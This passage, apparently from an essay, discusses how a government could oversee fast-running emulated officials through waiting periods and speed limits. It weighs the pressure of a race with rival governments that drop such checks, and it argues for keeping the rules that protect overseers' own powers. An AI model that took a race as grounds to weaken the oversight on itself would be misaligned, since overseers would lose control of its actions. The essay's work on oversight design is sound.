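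The official could work on other projects during the waits, so total output would fall by much less. Drafting laws, analyzing data and looking for errors would need no wait. Neither would AI safety research, the main job people propose for fast emulations, including in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. A government could let emulated researchers think and write at full speed, and check only the results it planned to use.

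Competition from a rival government is a more serious worry. If the rival let its emulated officials act without any waits, it could finish the same five steps 50 days sooner. The careful government might then lose a contest in which the first to finish gets most of the benefit, such as a race to buy a scarce resource. The rival's unsupervised officials may well make a disastrous mistake, but that is little comfort if the mistake also harms everyone else, or if the rival happens to avoid one.

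Limiting how fast emulated officials may run would remove their speed advantage over human overseers, but it would slow a government racing against rivals even more than waiting periods would. The rivals might agree on common speed limits or waiting periods, but each would gain by cheating and would find it hard to check whether the others were complying.

A government in a real race with a rival could reasonably shorten some waiting periods by public vote, for named kinds of act and for a fixed time, and accept a higher risk of losing money or signing bad contracts. It would have much less reason to relax the rules that protect the overseers' own powers, because winning the race might require buying something before the committee can meet but would hardly ever require changing the auditors' passwords.
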